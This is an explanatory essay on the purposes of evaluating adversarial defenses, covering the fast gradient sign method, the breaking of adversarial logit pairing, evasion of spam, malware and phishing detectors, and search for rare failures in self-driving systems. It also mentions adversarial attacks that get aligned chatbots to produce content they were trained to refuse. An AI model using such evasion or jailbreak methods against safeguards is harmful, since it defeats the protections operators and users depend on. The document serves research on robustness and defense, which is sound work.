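# Why Adversarial Defenses Are Evaluated: Protecting Deployed Systems and Measuring Worst-Case Performance

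## Adversarial examples, defenses and the three reasons for evaluating them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine learning model produce a wrong or forbidden output. It may be a photograph with faint noise added, a spam email full of misspellings, or a message that gets a chatbot to write what its developers trained it to refuse. A defense is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to reduce such failures. Researchers have proposed many defenses since 2013, and most soon failed under closer testing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes this record largely to the difficulty of testing defenses. The paper is a guide to evaluating defenses, and it lists the reasons for doing so before giving advice on method.

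### The basic terms

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration of an adversarial example. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and shifted each pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The result looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

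What matters is the choice of up or down for each pixel. A classifier learns by reducing a cost, a measure of how wrong its output is for the correct label, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise that cost. The perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the cost and ε the size of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, and they explained its success by way of linear models. Such a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. With ε at 0.007, an average weight of 0.01 and 100,000 pixel values (figures chosen only for illustration), each pixel contributes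 0.00007 and the total moves by 7. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. Deep networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that a perturbation built against one network could make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the same image.

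Definitions of an adversarial example vary, though the panda has led many readers to think it must be a tiny, invisible change to a real input. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, said in a lecture that the field had no standard definition. He preferred one from an OpenAI post, which requires only that an attacker intend the input to cause a mistake. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official terminology is closer to the panda. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to an original. An advertisement that a spammer draws from scratch to get past a filter fits the broad definition but does not clearly fit the narrow one.

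Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a defense called adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating adversarial examples against the current version of the model and trains it to label them correctly. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this training reduced the error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Errors on ordinary digits also fell slightly, and the paper's abstract mentions only that improvement. So the word "defense" need not imply a concern about security. Carlini and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use it for any method of making a model robust to attack, whatever the motive.

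A figure such as 17.9% means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do. A threat model specifies the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In an untargeted attack the goal is any wrong answer, and in a targeted attack it is a particular one. For a malware scanner, often the only error that counts is classifying a malicious program as harmless. Carlini and colleagues want a threat model even where nobody expects an attack. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an unlimited attacker could alter an image until it really showed something else.

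For images, the usual way to limit an attacker's capabilities is to fix a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an input that the threat model allows. The most common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 8/255 as a typical bound from the field's early work. Under this bound, a pixel value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may become any whole number from 92 to 108. With 17 options for each pixel value, even a small photograph has too many allowed versions to check one by one. Other tasks need different sets. For example, a malware author may rewrite a program in any way that preserves its harmful behavior.

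Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, and can compute gradients as in the panda case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. The number of queries may be limited, and the system may return a confidence score or only a label. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between gray-box. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and say the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries.

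An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defense it targets. Adversarial examples may still exist even if a defense makes the model's gradients useless for the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who understands the defense can look for them with a different loss function, or estimate the gradients from the model's answers to many queries. The 17.9% above comes from one fixed attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that this attack was never intended as a strong test of robustness, and that evaluators should never rely on it alone.

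### The list of February 2019

Carlini and eight co-authors, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, wrote that there are many valid reasons to study defenses and gave three common ones.

The first reason is "to defend against an adversary who will attack the system". People will attack a deployed system as long as they gain from its misbehaviour, and the harm depends on the system and the attacker. For example, a pornographic image may get past a content filter, a scanner may pass a malicious file as benign, an ad-blocker may mistake an advertisement for ordinary content, or a digital assistant may mishear its commands. This purpose can be called deployment protection. The evaluator wants to learn whether a defense stops the attackers that a particular deployed system will face.

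Another reason to evaluate defenses is "to test the worst-case robustness of machine learning algorithms", or worst-case measurement for short. The adversary here is a measurement tool, and no real attacker need exist. Real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict, and random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, so a tester would almost always be unable to distinguish this system from one that never fails. A search designed to cause failures can distinguish them. According to the paper, if a powerful adversary tries to cause a failure and cannot, that is strong evidence that no unforeseen accident will cause one either.

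The last reason is "to measure progress of machine learning algorithms towards human-level abilities", which amounts to a human comparison. By 2019 machines were close to people, or ahead of them, at Go, chess and the classification of natural images. Under attack the picture was very different. Small perturbations could often push a classifier with better-than-human accuracy down to the level of random guessing, well below the score of even the least informed person. The authors took this as a sign that people and machines reach their decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. (A footnote concedes that people who have very little time to look also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.)

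"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" argues that the reason for evaluating a defense should shape how it is evaluated. For example, researchers might want to stop a real adversary from fooling a specific spam detector, assuming that the adversary cannot directly access the underlying model. Or they might want to know how badly a self-driving car's vision system could fail. According to the paper, these two evaluations will look very different.

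For the spam filter, the evaluator has to find out what spammers can do: how many messages they can send, whether they learn which ones arrived, and how far they can disguise an advertisement before it stops selling anything. For the car, the evaluator has to choose a range of altered road scenes and search for any scene in that range that makes the model fail. Full access to the model's parameters helps with that search, and it does not matter that a vandal at the roadside would not have it. The same paper calls for an "infinitely thorough" attacker for all three purposes, which partly conflicts with its own contrast between purposes.

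The paper uses self-driving cars as an example both of systems that need protection from attackers and of systems whose worst-case performance should be measured. It lists an altered road sign as an example of a real attack, but acknowledges in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm such cars. Because the same software can be evaluated for either purpose, knowing which software a paper tested is not enough to tell which kind of evaluation it carried out.

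### How the list changed between 2018 and 2026

The earliest work on adversarial images had little to do with security. Szegedy and colleagues presented their finding as a puzzle about what neural networks learn, and Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to explain it and improve training. Within a few years, a large literature was promoting defenses against small perturbations as protection from attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (July 2018) found the same rules in well over fifty recent papers and could not match them to any convincing real threat. They asked researchers to be more explicit about their motives, either by modeling a realistic attacker or by giving another reason, probably not a security one, for studying small perturbations.

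This divided the work into security and everything else. Gilmer and colleagues' second group included work on how well models generalize to new data and work that imitates biology, and they suggested that much of the perturbation literature would fit better there, as a contribution to machine learning. Carlini (2018) made a similar division in an October talk, *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, which answered the question of why anyone should care about adversarial examples with two slides, "Make ML robust" and "Make ML better". Four months later, the 2019 list kept security as one item and split the rest into worst-case measurement and comparison with humans. Goodfellow co-wrote both the July 2018 paper and the 2019 list.

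*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), which attacks language models trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, returns to a list of two. Its "two primary reasons" for studying adversarial examples are to evaluate systems in the presence of real adversaries and to understand a system's worst-case behaviour. It drops the comparison with humans without explaining why. The subject may be part of the reason, since people agree on the label for a picture of a panda, but it is less clear how a human would score on a test of resisting prompts that make a chatbot swear. The paper now uses the self-driving car only as an example of worst-case behaviour, which is worth testing even for researchers who doubt that anyone would really try to make the car crash.

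These authors also stated their motive, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. They mainly wanted to measure the worst-case behaviour of current training methods. They mostly had no particular practical adversary in mind, though they thought their attacks would probably work in practice too.

The most recent version divides the reasons differently. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando and colleagues question whether research on attacks against language models is making progress. They give "(at least) two valid reasons" for such work, which are to study real-world security vulnerabilities and to advance scientific understanding. They ask researchers to state which reason they have, and readers to judge the work accordingly. The two reasons differ mostly in how precisely the problem must be defined. Showing that people can manipulate a language model into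 producing harmful text can be valuable for security even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely, provided the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems that allow proper measurement, modeled on the older limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel.

This change leaves deployment protection more or less intact. Worst-case measurement mostly falls under scientific understanding, at least where somebody has defined the set of inputs. Human comparison could go there too, although Rando and colleagues do not mention it. Some cases fit badly, such as a manufacturer that tests a car's vision system against the worst scenes it could meet on the road, with no attacker in mind and no scientific aim. The 2019 list clearly covers this case and the 2026 pair does not, though the words "at least" leave room for it.

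Carlini is an author of the 2019, 2023 and 2026 versions, so their differences don't reflect a dispute between rival groups. The only distinction all three make is between defending against real attackers and other reasons for evaluating defenses. The 2019 list divides the reasons most finely, and its three purposes can be written as the following questions.

| Purpose | Question asked | Kind of answer sought |
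|---|---|---|
| Deployment protection | Does the defense stop the attackers whom this particular system will face? | A judgement about one system in use: how often attacks within those attackers' means succeed, and with what harm |
| Worst-case measurement | How badly can the model fail on any input in a stated set, whoever or whatever supplies it? | A figure or a proof that covers the whole set, such as the share of test inputs for which no allowed change makes the model fail |
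| Human comparison | How far do the model's failures differ from those of people on the same task? | The size and nature of the gap between machine and human performance on comparable inputs |

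## Protecting a deployed system: what counts as success

When an email provider adds a defense to its spam filter, it wants less spam to reach its users without losing more of their ordinary mail. Knowing that somebody could still write a message that gets through is of little use to the provider, because somebody almost always could. A defense meant to protect a particular deployed system succeeds if it lowers the expected harm from the attackers that system will probably face, and if ordinary users can accept any problems it causes them. It can do this even if some attacks still work. The expected harm from an attack is the chance that it happens and works, multiplied by the damage it does.

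### Breakable but useful

In the mid-2000s, spammers misspelled words to get past filters that looked for those words. *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching* (Sculley, Wachman and Brodley) lists the 25 most common of the hundreds of variants of "Viagra" in a 2005 collection of spam, including "Vi@gra", "Viaggra" and "V1AAGRRA". A filter that works with whole words has to learn each variant separately, and most are rare.

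Their filter instead cuts a message into short overlapping runs of characters. "Viaggra" still contains "Via", "iag" and "gra", so it looks much like the correct spelling. The filter also records a version of each run without its second character. The run "iag" from "Viagra" and the run "i@g" from "Vi@gra" both become "ig", so those two spellings match there too. A simple linear classifier learns how strongly each fragment indicates spam.

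Four versions of the filter were entered in a 2006 competition. On a public set of English email, one version scored a random spam message as less spam-like than a random legitimate message about 6 times in 10,000, compared with about 30 for the median entry. On one private collection, all four versions did slightly worse than the median. Nobody in the competition designed spam to beat this filter, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attack. Gilmer and colleagues still cite the work as a good example of security research, because spammers were using the trick at the time. They add that the filter would still fail in the worst case.

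Statistical malware detectors, which learn from examples to tell harmful programs from harmless ones, are also easy to evade. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic tools to disguise real malware. EMBER, a well-known research classifier, failed to detect 98.35% of one set of 44,347 disguised files and 92.20% of another set of 33,596.

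Those rates don't measure how much of the malware reaching a given company has been through such tools, so a detector may still be useful there. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical detectors assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them. The detector may only need to catch known malware families that unsophisticated attackers keep reusing, or to sort files that have already caused trouble so that the right expert sees each one sooner.

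### Weighing ordinary errors against attacks

Defenses often make a model worse at its normal work, and the operator has to decide whether the protection is worth it. If π is the share of inputs that come from attackers, then

expected accuracy = (1 − π) × clean accuracy + π × accuracy under attack.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. Accuracy under attack here means accuracy on the inputs this system's attackers actually send, which may be much higher than accuracy against the best possible attack.

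Suppose an undefended model gets 80% of clean inputs right and 1% of hostile ones, while a defended model gets 72% and 30%. The defense lowers accuracy by 8 points on clean inputs and raises it by 29 points on hostile ones. If π is the fraction of inputs that are hostile, the two models are equally accurate when 8(1 − π) = 29π, so π = 8/37, or about 22%. If only 5% of inputs are hostile, the undefended model is right 76% of the time and the defended one 70%.

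This calculation counts all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one piece of spam through. In other cases, errors on hostile inputs are worse than ordinary ones. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error on a hostile input is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, the break-even share in the illustration drops from 22% to 8/(8 + 290), or about 2.7%. If an ordinary error is ten times as bad as one on a hostile input, the share rises to 73%.

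Raff and colleagues built a similar model. They assumed, in the defense's favor, that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. Even so, with equal costs and 1% of inputs hostile, a company with a 95% accurate model would benefit from the defense only if it lowered accuracy by less than 0.95 points. Robust training can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. They therefore advise most companies against it, with exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models are built into other companies' products.

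This advice depends heavily on π being small, and the values Raff and colleagues use for it are mostly their own judgement. An operator can get a better estimate by checking a random sample of the model's inputs by hand, as they recommend. If reviewers look at 1,000 random inputs and find no attacks, π is probably below about 0.3%, provided they can recognize an attack. But π can also change in response to the defense, because a spammer whose messages stop arriving may give up or may send ten times as many.

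### The case of adversarial logit pairing

A real defense shows how much such a decision depends on the measured accuracy under attack. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes a defense tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier gives each possible label a raw score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Kannan and colleagues generated an adversarial version of each training image and penalized the model if its logits for the original and adversarial images differed.

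They reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 0.7% for a normally trained model and 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 72%. Their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and took at most ten small steps, each following the model's gradients.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a plot that applies the expected-accuracy formula to three models. Each model's expected accuracy falls in a straight line from its clean accuracy at π = 0 to its accuracy under attack at π = 1. The undefended model starts highest and falls fastest. Its line crosses the one for logit pairing at π = 7.1%, so logit pairing is the better choice only if attackers are present at least that often. Adversarial training without the pairing is not the best of the three at any value of π, although it beats logit pairing on clean images and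 the undefended model under attack.

The same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a model that the defense's inventors had released. Using the inventors' own code, they found that raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps in their own version of the attack, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The attack needed more steps because the defense had made the path to an adversarial example bumpier, but it still succeeded.

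If the plot used the accuracy figures above, the undefended model must have been about two points better on clean images. If logit pairing's true accuracy under attack is 0.6% and the undefended model gets nothing right, the defense gains 0.6 points instead of 27, and the break-even share rises from 7.1% to roughly 78%. A company that expected 10% of its inputs to be hostile would have adopted the defense based on the original figure and rejected it based on the corrected one. The original figure might hold against attackers who stop after ten steps, the number specified in the caption, but an attacker with full access to the model has no reason to stop there.

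The inventors acknowledged the result privately, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. So the test did not directly refute the 27.9%, though the model people could download was the weaker one.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, then examined more versions of the defense. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection, they cut the accuracy of another released model from 31.8% to 3.6%. They noted that Engstrom and colleagues had tested only a model trained on clean examples, whereas the defense's inventors mainly recommended a half-and-half mix of clean and adversarial ones. For that mix, adding logit pairing raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, for a break-even share of about 21%. With purely adversarial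 training, it raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2, for a break-even share of about 95%. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the remaining gains were real or came from attacks getting stuck.

Kannan and colleagues wrote that their defenses were not yet enough to secure a real system, and that someone might develop attacks against them.

### The test set attack and Goodfellow's dissent

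Instead of perturbing images, an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, after the examples researchers hold back to measure accuracy. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to it because none had zero test error.

A defense that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. In the illustration above, the undefended model gets 20% of ordinary inputs wrong and the defended one 28%. An attacker who submits five random inputs has a 67% chance of at least one error from the undefended model and an 81% chance from the defended one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume a system becomes less secure when its test error rises. They found users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, doing something similar for fun. The users had posted pictures of a granola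 bar and a traffic cone that fooled the app, apparently without knowing any machine learning.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this argument in a separate subsection of the same paper. In his view, security usually depends on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat an error, and whether the same input fools many different models, rather than on the number of possible errors. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one perturbed version of each image. These versions make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible images, but they cause errors with very high probability on most undefended models, and anyone who can compute the gradient can find them. Removing these errors could make a system safer even if the model then made more mistakes elsewhere.

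Which side is right seems to depend on what the attacker needs. A troll who wants to get any one of many banned pictures onto a social media site can try them all, so a higher rate of missed pictures helps directly. A spammer needs a particular advertisement to get through, preferably many times, and gains nothing if the filter misjudges somebody else's newsletter. The error a spammer needs is much closer to the kind that worried Goodfellow. He also thought it unrealistic to assume either that attackers are never present or that they always are, and recommended the break-even plot as one way to choose between models.

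### What an attack costs the attacker

Whether anyone attacks at all depends partly on money. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula for an attacker who wants profit:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on a classifier as to attacks on ordinary software. The attacker will also compare the value of an attack with that of other ways to reach the same goal. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could design a subtle pattern of stickers, but this takes expertise and may not work on the real car. Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking the sign over is easier. Raff and colleagues say a malware author can use a cheap off-the-shelf "packer", which scrambles a program's contents, instead of studying the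 detector. If an easier method still works, a defense against the adversarial attack may prevent very little harm.

The defender can also make attacks less worthwhile without changing the model. A site that bans an account the first time it uploads a prohibited picture gives an attacker few guesses, and users who flag bad content can correct some of the classifier's errors. A voice assistant can alert its owner whenever it receives a command. Raff and colleagues review a case in which criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They suggest registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key, rather than building a face recognizer that is harder to fool.

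Researchers reverse-engineered an antivirus product from Cylance and found pieces of text that made it treat a file as safe. When they added this text to malware, the product let it through. Cylance sells the product to home users, so any attacker can obtain a copy and study it. Raff and colleagues regard a more robust model as one of the few workable defenses in this case.

Phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, show why a better classifier may not raise the attacker's costs. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of detector on 30 website features, such as the form of the links and the age of the domain. They assigned a cost to each change a phisher could make to these features. Fixing a suspicious link might cost one or two units, because a phisher can do it within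 a day, while making a new domain look old costs at least four. Most phishing campaigns last less than three days, so changes that take weeks are of little use.

The four detectors were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate on unaltered sites. For all four, the median cost of the cheapest successful evasion was 2 units, and three features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes. Switching classifiers therefore did almost nothing for security. The defender would have to remove the features that are cheap to change or make them harder to fake, and removing only some of them isn't enough. A set of eight features that emphasized slow-changing signals still included the site's security certificate, which a phisher can replace in a day, and the median cost stayed at 2. These costs are assumed rather than measured from actual spending, although the results depended on which changes were cheaper,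 not on the exact numbers.

### When attacking gets cheaper

A judgement that nobody will bother to attack a system depends on what an attack would cost and earn. In a hypothetical case, an exploit would earn $2 from each of 10,000 users and cost $50,000 to develop, so the attacker would lose $30,000. If the development cost falls to $5,000, the same exploit makes a profit of $15,000, although neither the software nor its defenses have changed. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models would lower costs in this way and make it profitable to attack software with few users, which had been safe mainly because it wasn't worth a human expert's time. They wrote that the models were not yet as good as expert humans at finding or exploiting flaws.

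That assessment held for about a year. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so they could secure their software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement over earlier models on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

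The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview was perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher, but earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and a large rise in spending on the search could explain much of the jump in reported flaws. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

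None of this evidence is about adversarial examples, and it could imply either more or less risk to a classifier. If AI makes ordinary break-ins easier, some attackers will have even less reason to fool the model. But Raff and colleagues dismissed most white-box attacks as impractical because the attacker would usually have to break in and steal the model first, and easier break-ins weaken that argument. They also expected adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in as companies fixed their other security problems, and advised companies to include robustness in their long-term plans even if they didn't need it yet. An operator who decided in 2023 that a defense wasn't worth using would now have to re-estimate both π and attackers' likely access to the model.

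## Measuring worst-case performance: what the number means

To measure worst-case performance, an evaluator searches a chosen set of inputs for the one on which the model does worst, regardless of whether an attacker, a faulty sensor or bad weather would produce it. The measurement does not account for who will attack the system or how often.

### The two standard formulas

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness. One is the expected maximum loss:

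E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over every x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε.

In this formula, x is a test input, y is its correct answer and x′ is an altered version of x. The function D measures how far x′ is from x, for example by the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the limit on that distance. The model f outputs f(x′) for the altered version, and the loss L measures how wrong that output is. For each test input, "max" gives the highest loss among the altered versions within the limit, and E averages these losses over the test inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the share of test inputs for which some allowed change makes the model fail. Robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

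The other definition is the expected minimum distance to a failure:

E [ min D(x, x′) ], with the minimum over every x′ in A(x, y).

A(x, y) is the set of inputs that count as adversarial examples for x. Usually these are all the inputs the model gets wrong, but in a targeted attack they are the inputs that it gives one particular wrong label. The formula needs no ε because it measures how far the evaluator has to move x before the model fails. Some researchers report the median distance instead of the average.

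Two models can have the same average distance to the nearest failure but different robust accuracy. Suppose that for each of four images, model A's nearest failure is 12 pixel levels away, while model B's nearest failures are 2, 6, 10 and 30 levels away. Both average 12. With ε at 8, model A has a robust accuracy of 100% and model B has 50%. With ε at 20, model A drops to 0% and model B to 25%.

Both formulas take the worst case over altered versions of each input, then average over test inputs. Gilmer and colleagues write that the usual robustness figure is "not a worst case guarantee". A model with 99% robust accuracy still has a failure close to one in every hundred test inputs. Even with a perfect score on 10,000 randomly chosen images, a model could still have failures close to up to about 0.03% of images of the same kind, at 95% confidence.

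A guarantee for every input would require the maximum over all the inputs the model could ever receive. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treat this maximum as a separate quantity, the worst-case risk. They explain that it is hard to compute because there are far too many possible inputs to check and nobody knows the correct answer for most of them. Staying close to a labelled image gets around the lack of labels, since a small enough change should not change the correct answer. The figure averaged over labelled images is never higher than the true worst-case risk. Researchers usually have to estimate even that average, using attacks that may miss the maximum near each image.

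### Why random testing misses rare failures

If a system fails with probability p on each random trial, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a billion and n at a million, this gives the 2019 guide's figure of just under 0.1%. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about three billion tests, or 95 years at one test per second. A tester who runs a million tests and sees no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, a bound 3,000 times the true rate.

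Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. The researchers found a similar problem with a simulated humanoid figure that they had trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. It would therefore take about 330,000 random tests, more than the number of training episodes, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

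Their search program needed a median of 33 attempts to find a fall. They trained a second network to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using records from earlier versions of the figure, which fell much more often. The program drew a batch of random starting positions, tried the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the figure fell. In a driving simulator, the same method found a crash after a median of 5 attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing. As they acknowledge, the method depends on the finished system failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

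A simpler example shows where such an advantage comes from. Suppose a system depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether the sun is low, and fails on only one combination of them. There are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations, so a random trial has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the failure.

Now suppose a searcher learns after each trial how many of the 30 conditions match the failing combination. The searcher can start with any combination and switch one condition at a time, keeping the switch if the count rises and undoing it if the count falls. This finds the failure in at most 31 trials. A searcher who learns only whether the system passed or failed can rule out just one combination after each pass, so apart from avoiding repeats, this searcher does no better than random testing.

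Deliberately searching for a failure doesn't help much unless something measurable changes as the search gets closer to one. With image classifiers, something usually does, because the score for the correct label falls as the image approaches a failure. But both kinds of test could miss a failure that isn't preceded by such a change.

### What a failed search can establish

The 2019 guide's inference, from an adversary's failure to safety from chance events, needs three premises:

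1. The set that the adversary searches contains the events that can happen by chance.
2. The search would find a failure in that set if there were one.
3. "Failure" means the same thing in the search as it does in use.

Suppose an evaluator takes 10,000 road photographs and searches for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel that make a self-driving car's vision system miss a stop sign. The evaluator finds none. How much can we conclude about the car's safety?

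The set of altered photographs leaves out most of what can go wrong on a road. Fog and glare can change pixel values by much more than 8/255. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by this measure. Gilmer and colleagues add that a self-driving car has to cope with stop signs blown over by the wind, intersections where the sign is missing, and pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. The missing inputs weaken the inference. The set also contains many pixel patterns that no camera would ever produce, but these only make the test stricter. The evaluator could search over simulated weather, lighting and sign positions instead, which would bring the set closer to real driving.

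It is harder to judge whether the search would have found a failure, because a robust model and a weak search can produce the same result. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend checking new attacks by trying them on models that the evaluator has broken on purpose. For the car, the evaluator could train a copy of the vision system to miss any stop sign with a certain small mark on it, then see whether the search finds the mark.

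In their 2023 study of language models, Carlini and colleagues ran a similar check on the text attacks of the time. They tested the best attacks on cases where they knew a failing input existed, and the attacks still didn't find it. They concluded that the failure of those attacks did not prove that the models were robust.

These two premises are in some tension. A set that includes every kind of weather and traffic is more realistic than a set of small pixel changes, but much harder to search thoroughly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a search can miss a rare behavior either because it explores the wrong kind of input or because it gets stuck before reaching the worst input.

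Finally, the evaluator counted wrong labels, but passengers care about whether the car stops. A wrong label need not cause a crash, since designers already have to build control systems that can handle a missed sign. However, finding no wrong labels doesn't show that the car will stop, because the vision system could label every sign correctly but too late for the car to brake.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this by testing a commercial self-driving truck's software in a simulator and counting collisions. They still had to decide which collisions to blame on the software. In one set of nine, avoiding four would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and they classed the other five as failures of the software's planning.

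### What a successful search leaves open

An adversary's success proves that a failure exists. It does not show how often the failure will happen by chance.

In Warner and colleagues' main scenario, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. They ran 2,000 simulations with noise drawn at random and saw no collisions. They then trained a search program to choose the noise, rewarding it for causing collisions and for choosing likely noise. The program caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 simulations. A different search method, which looked for a wider variety of failures, caused collisions in 3.1%.

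Both percentages measure how often a program caused a collision after it had learned how to. Neither is the truck's failure rate, and the two differ by a factor of 30 for the same truck. The random simulations are better evidence about chance failures, though they show only that a collision rate above about 0.15% is unlikely under that noise. The researchers made the noise at least as bad as the sensor's specification allows, so a sensor that meets the specification should do better.

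A failure can be easy to find on purpose and still be so rare that it is unlikely ever to happen by accident. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) showed this with an artificial task. A network was trained to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and shared a center, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search easily found points it misclassified.

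They then started from a random point and moved it in small steps toward a higher loss, returning it to its sphere after each step. Random testing could therefore have drawn any point they reached, and the search still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they could find was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

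The parameters of a simpler network show whether it makes any errors. One version again made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but 325 of its 500 key parameters were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy. Its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. At a billion random tests per second, finding the first error would take about 3,000 years on average.

They also proved that on this task, for any model that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. To double that limit, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. The minimum-distance formula can therefore give a worryingly small number for a model that almost never fails on random inputs. In their July 2018 paper on the rules of adversarial example research, Gilmer and colleagues cautioned that nobody had shown such a tight relationship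 between error rate and distance for real images.

Training can move average and worst-case performance in opposite directions. The researchers started the simpler network from settings that produced no errors, then trained it further. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the researchers could find adversarial examples again.

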